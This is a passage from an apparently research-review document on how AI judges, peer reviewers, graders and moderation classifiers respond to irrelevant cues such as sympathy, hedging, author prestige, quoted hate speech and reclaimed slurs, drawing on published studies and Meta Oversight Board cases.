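GPT-4o's lack of a sympathy effect doesn't extend to every model or every version of the task. Four newer models could read the case in full, whereas GPT-4o was given summaries of the longest documents. Llama 4 Scout showed a sympathy effect, and so did GPT-4.1 at one of two randomness settings. Gemini 3 Pro showed none, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant at one setting. GPT-4o received the sympathetic details word for word in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, although the paper suggests that summarising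 may have removed them.

The defendant's character did affect GPT-4o's answers when the researchers told it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, though the paper describes the direction of this effect inconsistently. Telling it to take sympathy into account did not make his character affect its answers, and it often replied that his good deeds did not reduce his guilt.

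### Emotional statements to a jury

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. An expert rated the seriousness of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15. Depending on the model, the verdict stayed the same in 68% to 86% of cases. When it changed, it often became harsher, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. The average changes were small, ranging from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3.

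One simulated juror treated an expression of regret as an admission. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the defendants' statements contained more than emotion. A defendant might claim self-defence, apologise or contradict the evidence, and a juror should consider all of these. The study doesn't report how often a model changed its verdict when asked the same question twice, so some of the changes in verdict may be noise.

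A match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background generally predicted leniency better than the statement's emotional force or remorse did. But Wu had assigned each simulated juror a political outlook, so the models may have just been following those assignments.

The comparison with people relies mainly on published jury research. In one experiment that Wu cites, 66% to 75% of jurors kept their first opinion, similar to the figures for the models. But the jurors and the models judged different cases, so the similarity doesn't show whether emotional statements sway people more than models.

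### The psychology of vividness

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on vividness in 1982 and found that it affected persuasion less than supposed. Vivid stories had been expected to persuade people more than dull ones because they hold attention and are easier to remember. There is therefore no large, dependable vividness effect in people to compare AI judges with.

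More recent work suggests that vivid writing can do harm without being more persuasive. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) used language models to add emotion to fallacious arguments while keeping the reasoning the same. One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. The rewrite added an invitation to imagine the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room. In a checked sample, 89% of the rewrites preserved the fallacy.

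People rated the emotional versions as only slightly more convincing than the originals, but they were worse at spotting fallacies in them. Their accuracy at deciding whether an argument was fallacious fell by 5.5% in relative terms, and their F1 score for naming the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%. They did better when an argument made them feel enjoyment than when it made them feel fear or sadness. The shark column's gory opening might likewise make it little more convincing, yet make readers less likely to notice a flaw in the drowning figures.

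This experiment is close to the missing one on vivid examples, but it used people as the judges. Giving the same pairs of arguments to AI judges would show whether emotional detail also makes them worse at finding fallacies.

### Why the results differ

In *The Silent Judge*, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured stories with a human label over those with an AI label by 22 points. In *Label Over Logic?*, the same model's ratings of logic did not depend significantly on the label. Newer models may be better at ignoring labels, but that can't fully explain why the two kinds of label experiment gave different results.

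The tasks were very different. In the first experiment, judges saw two stories with contrasting labels side by side and chose the better one. If the stories are about equally good, a judge that has to choose may use the label to break the tie. In the second experiment, judges saw one labeled comment and assessed the comment's logic. A judge with such a specific quality to look for has less need of a label.

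The moral passages support this explanation. The same negative passages barely changed GPT-4.1's judgments when one action was clearly right, but changed them substantially when both actions broke a rule. In the war crimes case, GPT-4o had a legal question to answer and an earlier decision to apply, and it mostly applied that decision. Having a rule to follow probably helps, though no experiment has given the same judge the same case with and without a rule.

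The kind of cue matters too. Dates swayed GPT-4o more on factual answers than on stories, so open-ended tasks don't always make judges easier to sway. A date has some bearing on facts but almost none on fiction. Emotional passages had large effects on moral verdicts, perhaps because disgust and disapproval often appear together in the text that models learn from.

There is little evidence on how these effects differ between older and newer models. The largest label effects came from models that are now old, such as Claude 3 Haiku, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed a sympathy effect that GPT-4o did not. Among the models Shaw and colleagues tested, larger ones were only slightly less sensitive to the passages, and some were more sensitive than smaller models from the same family.

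Only two of these studies gave people and models the same material, and the models were swayed less in both. Both studies asked fairly well-defined questions, about logic or a point of law, and models seem hardest to sway on questions like these. The law students still ignored sympathy about as well as GPT-4o did. Nobody has asked people to choose between stories dated 1950 and 2025, or to judge everyday behaviour after reading about the drunk man at the station. People might do better than the models on those tasks, since one bad-tempered morning seems unlikely to make them condemn nearly everything, as Gemma did.

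## Do AI reviewers and graders notice whether a report's evidence supports its claims?

A scientific paper states its claims and sets out the evidence for them, so an AI reviewer should notice when the two don't match. AI systems already do a lot of this reviewing. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The reviews contained no scores and replaced no human reviewers, but the senior committee members who decided on the papers could read them.

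Other uses are less visible. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that language models may have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences. Some automated writing systems also use an AI reviewer to score each draft, and they keep a revision only if the score doesn't fall. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) warns that the use of AI reviewers has outpaced methods for evaluating them.

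### Confident and hedged versions of the same paper

*Style over Substance* (Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether AI reviewers respond to a paper's style. (The study of emotion descriptions mentioned earlier has the same main title.) The researchers took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. They told Claude Opus 5 to rewrite each one in four styles while keeping the scientific content, structure and length the same. One version had the wide vocabulary and varied sentences that linguists associate with native English speakers. Another had the narrower range associated with non-native writers, but without grammatical mistakes. The third sounded more confident, and the fourth more hedged. In one sample passage, the confident version says a problem "poses a clear methodological challenge", and the hedged version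 says it "appears challenging".

Six AI reviewers read the versions one at a time, without the authors' names, and gave each a full review and a rating from 1 to 10. The writer's apparent native language made little difference, and none of the six showed a significant preference. The rewrites were strong enough to expose a preference. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to put substantial weight on style, it favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the other.

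All six reviewers scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one. The last two columns of the table show how often only one version of a paper scored above the acceptance threshold of 4.5.

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
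| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Gemma and Qwen rated most papers far above the threshold, so their preference rarely changed a decision. Gemini's ratings varied a lot when it reviewed the same text repeatedly, so many of its reversals are probably noise.

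The reviewers' stated reasons changed too. Their comments on the confident versions were more positive about presentation, which is reasonable, but also about methodology, theory and contribution, even though the research was the same.

The reviewers seem to have penalised hedging more than they rewarded confidence. All six scored the hedged versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above them. The confident versions were close to the originals, with 0.8 hedges per 1,000 words instead of 1.5. The hedged versions had 13.6, or more than 100 in an 8,000-word paper. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions, all three reviewers they tested gave lower scores.

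Hedging weakens a paper's claims as well as affecting its style. A reviewer could fairly mark down a paper with 100 hedges for being tiresome to read or for claiming a smaller contribution. But the evidence hadn't changed, and it supported the weaker claims at least as well as the stronger ones, so there was no good reason to think worse of the methodology.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most one-sided preference for the confident versions of papers. On the original papers, though, it agreed with human reviewers slightly more than they agreed with each other, so a conference that checked only for agreement with people would have chosen it and missed the bias.

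### Papers with faulty reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, damaged the reasoning in papers without changing their style. They treat a paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a main finding. Starting from 133 accepted conference papers, they had GPT-4o-mini break one link at a time. Some edits turned a correlation into a cause or removed a condition from the main finding. Others added a result to the conclusions that no experiment had produced, or weakened a reported result so that the conclusion no longer followed. In one paper, an edit lowered a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807.

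The researchers also made harmless copies, changing only spelling, layout, grammar or use of the passive voice. Twelve automatic reviewers then assessed 391 faulty copies and 540 harmless ones. A good reviewer should have commented more on the soundness of the faulty copies, made fewer positive remarks about them and scored them lower. None of the twelve reacted significantly more to the faulty reasoning than to the harmless edits on any of these measures.

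To check that the test could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych simulated a reviewer that mentioned each fault and lowered its score. They measured how differently each reviewer reacted to faulty copies and harmlessly edited ones, then divided that difference by how much its reactions usually varied after harmless edits. The simulated reviewer scored 1.70 and the best AI reviewer scored 0.13. Harmless edits changed many of the points the AI reviewers made, so they weren't just repeating the same review.

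So these reviewers responded to the surface of a paper but showed no reliable response to its reasoning. However, they were built on models no newer than GPT-4.1, and much stronger models are now available. The faults were also not always clear-cut. Human checkers judged that about 90% of the edits damaged a paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about individual edits, such as inserting the word "significant".

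### Wrong numbers and missing evidence

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on 60 new papers, along with copies in which five numbers in the text contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews of these copies quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Some reviews may only have repeated a wrong number in their summary, so we can't tell how many recognised it as an error.

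A small deduction for five wrong numbers might be reasonable, because a reviewer who sees the right values in the tables could take the wrong ones for typos. The models' response to missing evidence is harder to defend. When Nguyen and Bagci deleted the experiments section and every table, Opus lowered its score by about 6 points, Sonnet by about 2.5, and Haiku not at all. Sonnet's drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper, which averaged 3.8 to 4.8 points for Haiku and Sonnet.

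In the style experiment, hedging lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6's papers by about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or roughly 4% of the scale. Removing nearly all the evidence lowered scores by 2.5% of the scale with Sonnet 5.5. The comparison is rough because the models, papers and scales differ, but a good reviewer would lower scores far more for missing evidence than for hedging.

An AI reviewer's comments can identify weaknesses that its score doesn't reflect. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) examined articles that human reviewers scored low but AI reviewers did not. Both kinds of review often pointed to limited significance and weak methods, but the AI reviews did so in a more positive tone. This is a problem for automated writing systems that rely on the score. When Nguyen and Bagci had an AI agent revise papers with planted errors,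 the versions that still contained about three errors each scored 27.0 on average in a fresh review, about the same as versions with no planted errors left, which scored between 26.9 and 27.5.

### Errors that AI reviewers find

The comments themselves are often good. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system found 71 of them and the worst 30, while all the systems together found 93. For the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Together with the weak reactions to the missing experiments and tables, this suggests that AI reviewers notice mistakes in the text more readily than missing information. Litvak did not count false positives, so a system could have found many of the errors by flagging nearly everything.

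The AAAI-26 system found 64% of 783 errors that an AI model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference, compared with 43% for a single prompt asking for a review. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors in how a paper presented its significance (45%). Biswas and colleagues also surveyed authors and committee members, who rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and overemphasized minor issues. Participation was voluntary, so these respondents may not be typical.

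*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison between AI reviewers and people. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated people, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

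Some of this advantage may come from the format, because Kim and colleagues limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper. The human reviews contained about nine on average, including small points that the AI reviewers had to leave out. Two AI reviewers also raised the same issue 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a panel of AI reviewers would add less variety than you'd expect from its size.

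These results are compatible with those of Dycke and Gurevych. The newer reviewers used better models, and AAAI's system also ran code and made separate passes for different kinds of error. The studies also differed in what they measured. Litvak and Biswas and colleagues checked whether a review mentioned a particular error, while Dycke and Gurevych measured whether the whole review became more critical. An AI reviewer can mention an error without making the whole review more critical, and AAAI avoided much of this problem by leaving the scores to people.

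### Prestigious authors

Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers because a famous university can influence people's judgment of a paper. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also influences GPT-4o-mini, using ten papers from a leading journal with invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. In every field, the model gave the papers lower quality scores when the authors came from the little-known universities. The effects on recommendations to reject were smaller and mostly disappeared after correction for the number of tests, though the model recommended rejection significantly more often for papers attributed to women at the little-known universities than for those attributed to women at Harvard or Stanford.

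*Justice in Judgment* (2025) also found that AI reviewers gave higher ratings to authors who were senior, came from high-ranking institutions, or had long publication records. The bias sometimes didn't show in the final rating but did show in a "soft" score, which accounts for how likely the model was to give each of the other ratings. For example, a model might give two papers a 6 but have been close to giving one of them a 7.

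GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and Leysen and colleagues note that not every audit has found a prestige bias. An author's reputation may also help a reviewer judge whether to trust data they can't inspect. But Howell and colleagues asked for judgments of the same text, and it's hard to see why its quality would depend on the university.

### Honest disclosures

AI reviewers may take their criticisms from the weaknesses that a study's authors admit. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) found that AI reviews matched authors' disclosed limitations 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did. It points out that authors could exploit this by disclosing only trivial limitations to draw attention away from the serious ones.

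*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) notes that two major language-processing conferences tell reviewers not to penalise limitations that authors discuss seriously, and the instructions for AI reviewers in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) say that authors should generally be rewarded for being open about them. The 4.5 figure measures only the repetition of limitations, and a reviewer that repeats one hasn't necessarily lowered the paper's score. A better test would compare scores for the same paper with and without its limitations section. The nearest evidence is the penalty for hedging, which suggests that caution can lower a score even when it reveals no new weakness.

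Leysen and colleagues tested a different disclosure, the statement of AI use that ICLR 2027 requires from authors. They took 150 papers submitted to the conference and changed only that statement. Six AI reviewers wrote a total of 23,652 reviews. None rated papers significantly lower with a statement that AI had helped with the writing, code or research than with a statement that no AI was used.

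However, three reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the authors said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with drops of up to 0.48 points out of 10 for Gemini 4 Argon. All six gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. The researchers then simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings. In the settings where the agent statement significantly lowered ratings, it also raised by 8 to 18 percentage points the share of accepted papers that the reviewer rejected on a second review.

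A reviewer that can't rerun the experiments might reasonably doubt an AI agent's work, much as a grader might doubt a factual answer from 1950. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence more closely rather than deduct points. They used only one wording for each level of AI use, and only the statement that AI had done everything didn't say the authors took responsibility for the paper. That omission might explain part of the penalty for that statement.

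### Checking a report against its sources

An AI judge can't tell whether a report matches its evidence unless it sees the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a system that was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge could also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

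On a larger set of claims, the best judge without the sources had an accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with the sources had 0.775. Extra material can also distract a judge from the evidence. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a correct summary of a news article along with the article, it lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article. It presumably treated differences from the summary as errors.

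A short official-looking record can mislead judges more. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026) tested whether judges could tell that an answer cited an outdated internet standard. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of the old standard and its replacement. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. The researchers had deleted half of the links from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

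| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The record is more than a surface cue, because a complete one would settle the question, and the judges caught nearly every error when the record was correct. Their mistake was to trust it over the texts. They caught fewer errors even when the line was limited to the true statement that no replacement was recorded. When the judges were warned that the record was incomplete, or the line was labeled an unverified note, every judge except Gemma caught most of the errors it had missed because of the line, but false alarms also returned.

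Even without the record, the judges may have been using similar titles as a shortcut. Shah and colleagues included older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Whenever a judge wrongly called one of these standards outdated, its title was nearly identical to the newer document's.

### Tone in news articles and halo effects in essays

A news article's tone might influence how an AI judge labels its politics. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) compared left, centre and right labels for 1,265 articles. The labels came from experts at AllSides, which rates news for political slant, and from Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of GPT-4o-mini, one with extra training on expert labels. Chatterjee used Llama to score how positive each article was about its topics, then estimated whether this tone affected the label.

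Tone had no significant effect on the experts' or Llama's labels. It affected the specially trained model's labels for three of nine groups of topics, and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's labels for one. For example, a positive tone about social issues moved the trained model's labels to the left, and a positive tone about the Trump presidency moved them to the right. The trained model was the most accurate of the three, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect of tone.

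The average effects were tiny, about 1% to 2% of the distance between two neighbouring labels. Chatterjee didn't edit any articles, so something else that accompanies a positive tone might explain the effects. Treating praise for a politician as a sign of an article's politics may also be reasonable. The finding is therefore weak evidence that tone misled the model, though it is a reason to test the model on articles rewritten in a different tone.

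Essay graders are also prone to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the marks for separate qualities. A teacher who enjoyed the shark column's opening might give it a higher mark for evidence. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested AI graders for this effect. Its preregistered comparison suggested that their halo effects were at or above the upper end of the range for trained people, but the people and the AI graders had used different scoring schemes. On the same scheme, no AI grader showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the human raters.

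The researchers consider the question still open. They found a larger difference in severity, meaning how harshly each AI grader marked essays of the same quality. The graders' correlations with human marks, all between 0.47 and 0.56, didn't reveal this difference, because two graders can rank essays in much the same order even if one fails many more students.

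## Why do moderation systems remove posts that quote or condemn harmful speech?

A social media post gives an AI judge much less context than a paper or an essay does. When a two-sentence reply quotes a hateful post to condemn it, half the reply's words may come from that post, and those are often the most alarming ones.

### How a classifier learns the wrong evidence

Developers often build a dataset of hateful posts by searching for words that tend to occur in such posts, then asking people to label the results. According to Gligorić and colleagues, a typical question is whether the text contains rude, hateful or disrespectful language. A reply that quotes an insult to condemn it contains such language, so an annotator following the instructions could label it harmful. Earlier researchers found such mislabelled quotations in existing datasets.

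Correct labels wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because harmful words appear more often in harmful posts than in posts that quote or condemn them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 training posts contain a certain slur, and that 900 of them are hateful and 100 condemn it. Based on the slur alone, the odds that a post is hateful are 9 to 1, or 90%. If the post also contains a phrase that is 20 times as common in the condemning posts, such as "that's a lie", the odds fall to 9 to 20, or about 31%. But if a milder reply contains only wording that is four times as common in those posts, the odds are 9 to 4, or 69%, and a classifier with a threshold of 50% flags it. A classifier that has learned accurate statistics can therefore still flag people who disagree politely or indirectly.

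The names of groups also mislead classifiers. The neutral word "Muslim" appears in most attacks on Muslims and in most replies that defend them. Gligorić and colleagues cite earlier studies in which identity terms, swear words and features of dialect made classifiers more likely to label a text toxic. Posts with quotation marks may also contain worse language, because writers use the marks to distance themselves from words they would not otherwise repeat.

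Counterspeech can itself be hostile. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) studied 104 Reddit forums devoted to hate. Counterspeech there was less toxic than hate speech, but 88% more toxic than the forums' other posts. They measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that many platforms have used to rate comments. Quoted insults can raise a comment's Perspective score, so some of the measured toxicity may come from the people the writers were answering.

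Some of it is surely real, and removing a reply that harasses someone may be correct even if the reply condemns racism. TikTok's rules exempt counterspeech only if it doesn't harass. But wrongful removals do harm. Hickey and colleagues found that newcomers who posted hate speech in these forums were less likely to keep posting there if somebody answered with counterspeech than similar newcomers who received other replies or none.

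### An experiment on use and mention

Gligorić and colleagues ran two tests on their pairs of harmful posts and replies. In the first, they asked three OpenAI models whether each text used harmful language or only mentioned it. In the second, they asked the same models and several specialised classifiers whether each text was hate speech or misinformation. Experts wrote the replies to hateful posts, and social media users and recruited participants wrote the replies to misinformation.

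GPT-4 had the lowest average error rate on the first test, but it mistook mention for use in 20% of replies to hate speech and 23% of replies to misinformation. It made the opposite mistake only about 4% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo mistook mention for use in 7% to 8% of replies. But it also called half of the misinformation posts mentions, so it seems to have been biased towards that answer.

The table shows some of the results of the second test.

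| Task | System | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Hate speech | Perspective (toxicity) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Hate speech | RoBERTa hate speech | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| Hate speech | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Hate speech | GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | RoBERTa fake news | 97.9% | 5.1% |
| Misinformation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.1% | 13.9% |
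| Misinformation | GPT-4 | 10.2% | 8.0% |

ToxiGen HateBERT flagged a slightly larger share of the counterspeech (24.4%) than of the hate speech (22.2%). The fake news classifier flagged almost everything, including 98% of the replies that corrected misinformation. GPT-4 did far better than either, but the hate speech figures come from a small sample, and GPT-4's 8.9% figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

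Confusing use with mention probably caused some of these errors. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use in the first test, compared with 4.5% of those it had correctly identified as mention. But some replies may be harder to understand, which would lead to mistakes on both tests. A model can also recognise a quotation and still flag the person quoting, as GPT-4 did with that 4.5%.

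GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of the replies to attacks on Jewish people, compared with 9.1% for people of colour, 4.8% for Muslims and 0.8% for migrants. The researchers suggest that the models treat the mere mention of certain groups as impermissible. But they did not swap one group for another within the same reply, so the replies about some groups may also have repeated harsher claims.

For misinformation, the paper associates errors with words such as "mRNA", "gene" and "vaccine", and correct verdicts with blunt words such as "fake", "lies" and "misleading". This would fit the calculation above, in which only strong disagreement offsets the alarming words. However, the paper's formula and text define the two groups of replies in opposite ways, so this finding is less secure than the others.

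GPT-4 made more errors on replies that contained quotation marks, even though the marks should have helped. It wrongly flagged 25.0% of the replies to misinformation that contained them and 9.8% of those that didn't. For replies to hate speech, the figures were 28.6% and 7.2%, but these imply that only seven replies had quotation marks and that GPT-4 flagged two of them. We also don't know whether the marks themselves matter or only the severe words inside them, but testing the same replies with and without the marks would tell us.

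### Teaching the distinction in the prompt

Gligorić and colleagues next tried to correct GPT-4 by changing its instructions. In the full version, they defined use and mention and stated that mentioning hateful or misleading language doesn't make a text hateful or misleading. They also asked the model to think step by step and gave it worked examples of deciding whether the language was used or mentioned before classifying the text.

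| Instructions to GPT-4 | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Hate speech caught | Replies to misinformation wrongly flagged | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| With examples only | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| With the distinction only | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Full version | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The full version eliminated more than four-fifths of the false positives for hate speech and more than half for misinformation, but it caught about 2.4 percentage points less of the harmful content in each category.

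Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common hateful posts are relative to replies. With 100 of each, the new instructions would spare about 7 replies and miss about 2 more hateful posts. If hateful posts were ten times as common as replies, sparing the same 7 replies would mean missing about 24 more hateful posts. A platform might still accept this, because user reports can catch some of the missed posts, whereas people whose replies are removed may stop replying.

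The experiment had no human judges, so it can't show whether GPT-4 was worse than a human moderator. It also didn't include hateful posts disguised as criticism. Gligorić and colleagues warn that lenience towards counterspeech could let such posts through.

### Reclaimed slurs

A harmful word can appear in a harmless post without being quoted. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves with pride or affection. They are using the word, not mentioning it, so a prompt that explains the use-mention distinction won't help and may lead to the wrong answer.

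*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and the majority view determined whether the slur counted as reclaimed or derogatory. Four of the systems were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The ninth was Perspective, which Google is retiring.

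None of the systems agreed reliably with the communities. Across all three slurs, chance-corrected agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is no better than guessing. The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, for which almost every score was below 0. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were right more often, and only after the researchers gave them extra guidance.

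Models built for moderation did not consistently do better than general-purpose ones. ShieldGemma beat the general-purpose model it was built from, but WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. WildGuard's developers designed it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, so its results on social media posts show what can happen when a platform reuses a classifier for a different purpose, not that it fails at its intended job.

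The extra guidance defined reclaimed and derogatory uses. It helped GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. The researchers could not give this guidance to Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard because their categories are fixed.

Chance and Chang argue that the definitions changed how the models justified their verdicts more than how they reached them. When given the definitions, the models repeated the prompt's vocabulary in their explanations, whichever verdict they gave. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. ShieldGemma improved, but its violation scores fell for both reclaimed and derogatory posts, which increases the risk of missing real abuse. However, the scores fell about twice as far for reclaimed posts (0.13) as for derogatory ones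 (0.06), so the model may have become slightly better at telling them apart.

The comparison with people probably makes the systems look worse than they are. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the models' basic prompt didn't include this assumption. The same sentence can be affectionate or abusive depending on who wrote it, so the annotators had decisive information that the models lacked with this prompt. The longer prompt did include the assumption, so some of the improvement it produced may have come from that instead of from the definitions.

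The results for Omni-Moderation are hard to interpret for another reason. The paper reports explanations that Omni-Moderation wrote, but OpenAI's documentation describes a model that returns only flags and scores. All the language models in the audit date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but they would still have to judge posts that don't reveal who wrote them.

### Cases from Meta's Oversight Board

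Real disputes show more of the moderation process than these experiments do, including who made the mistake. The Oversight Board reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, about what to remove. The board is independent, and Meta funds it through a trust.

The Oversight Board's *Responding to antisemitism* describes an almost pure example of quoting harmful speech to condemn it. In January 2023, an Instagram user in Turkey posted a video that began with the musician Ye, formerly Kanye West, praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust. It then cut to a man, apparently a television reporter, who condemned the remarks and described how members of his family had died in the Holocaust. Meta removed the video under its rules against praising Hitler and against hate speech, although both rules allow people to share such material to condemn it. After the Board raised the case, Meta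 agreed that the second half clearly condemned the first and restored the video.

JTA's news report *Meta's Oversight Board urges improved distinction* attributed this mistake to Meta's hate speech detection software. In its own account, the Board doesn't say whether a person or a classifier made the decision. It repeats earlier recommendations that Meta check the accuracy of both human and automated decisions, and notes that Meta had declined to carry out the one on evaluating automated enforcement of its rules on dangerous individuals.

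The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* (2025) shows more clearly how automated systems and human moderators divide the work. An Instagram user posted eight images of a poem criticising Argentina's government and people who would not protest against it. The second image suggested that readers might feel unaffected because they weren't gay, trans, a woman, retired or a student, and it used slurs for gay and trans people. Meta's automated system flagged this image and sent it to a human moderator, who could not see the other seven. The moderator removed it, and a second reviewer upheld the decision on appeal.

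The software chose what the moderator saw, though it didn't remove the poem. The Board considered it virtually impossible to recognise the purpose of the slurs from the second image alone. Meta had also told the Board that it doesn't ask its moderators to infer a writer's intent unless the content makes that intent clear. A more capable AI reviewer would have had the same difficulty if Meta had shown it only that image.

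The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) describes how Meta mistakenly removed an image that contained no slur from a post of nine images. The post was about older lesbian couples in Brazil whose families and neighbours had called them close friends. Two of the other images did contain a slur for lesbians, which the user said she and others had reclaimed.

The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram* attributes the removal to reviewers focusing on a single image. That can't be the full explanation, because that image contained no slur. Perhaps the slur elsewhere in the set triggered the removal and Meta penalized the wrong image, but the Board doesn't say how the decision was made or whether a person made it.

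In June 2026 the Board decided five more cases together. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) lists the posts, all of which the company had removed and later restored. In one, a drag queen in Greece described themselves with a slur for gay men. Another, an Indian video about the 19th-century revolutionary Udaiya Chamar, repeatedly used the word "chamar". The word is a caste slur that some people have reclaimed, but it is also part of his name, so it would be difficult to tell his story without it.

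These cases show what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how often. The Board chooses which appeals to hear, and it issues its shorter "summary" decisions only when Meta has already admitted an error on the post.

### Abuse without the usual words

A system that relies on vocabulary should also miss abuse that avoids the flagged words. People use coded language, known as "algospeak", to get past moderation systems. In February 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people (*Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*).

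One was a Brazilian video about young footballers, captioned with a single monkey emoji, that included a film scene in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. The other was a comment on an Irish video. The video condemned a racist incident, but the commenter looked forward to "glorious fun" on the street with people represented by monkey emojis. A monkey emoji is harmless in most posts, so neither text contained much that a word-based classifier could use.

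Vocabulary and automation only partly explain the failure. Meta's classifiers identified both posts but took no action, and human reviewers left both up after users appealed. Twelve people had reported the Brazilian video, and 62 had reported the comment.

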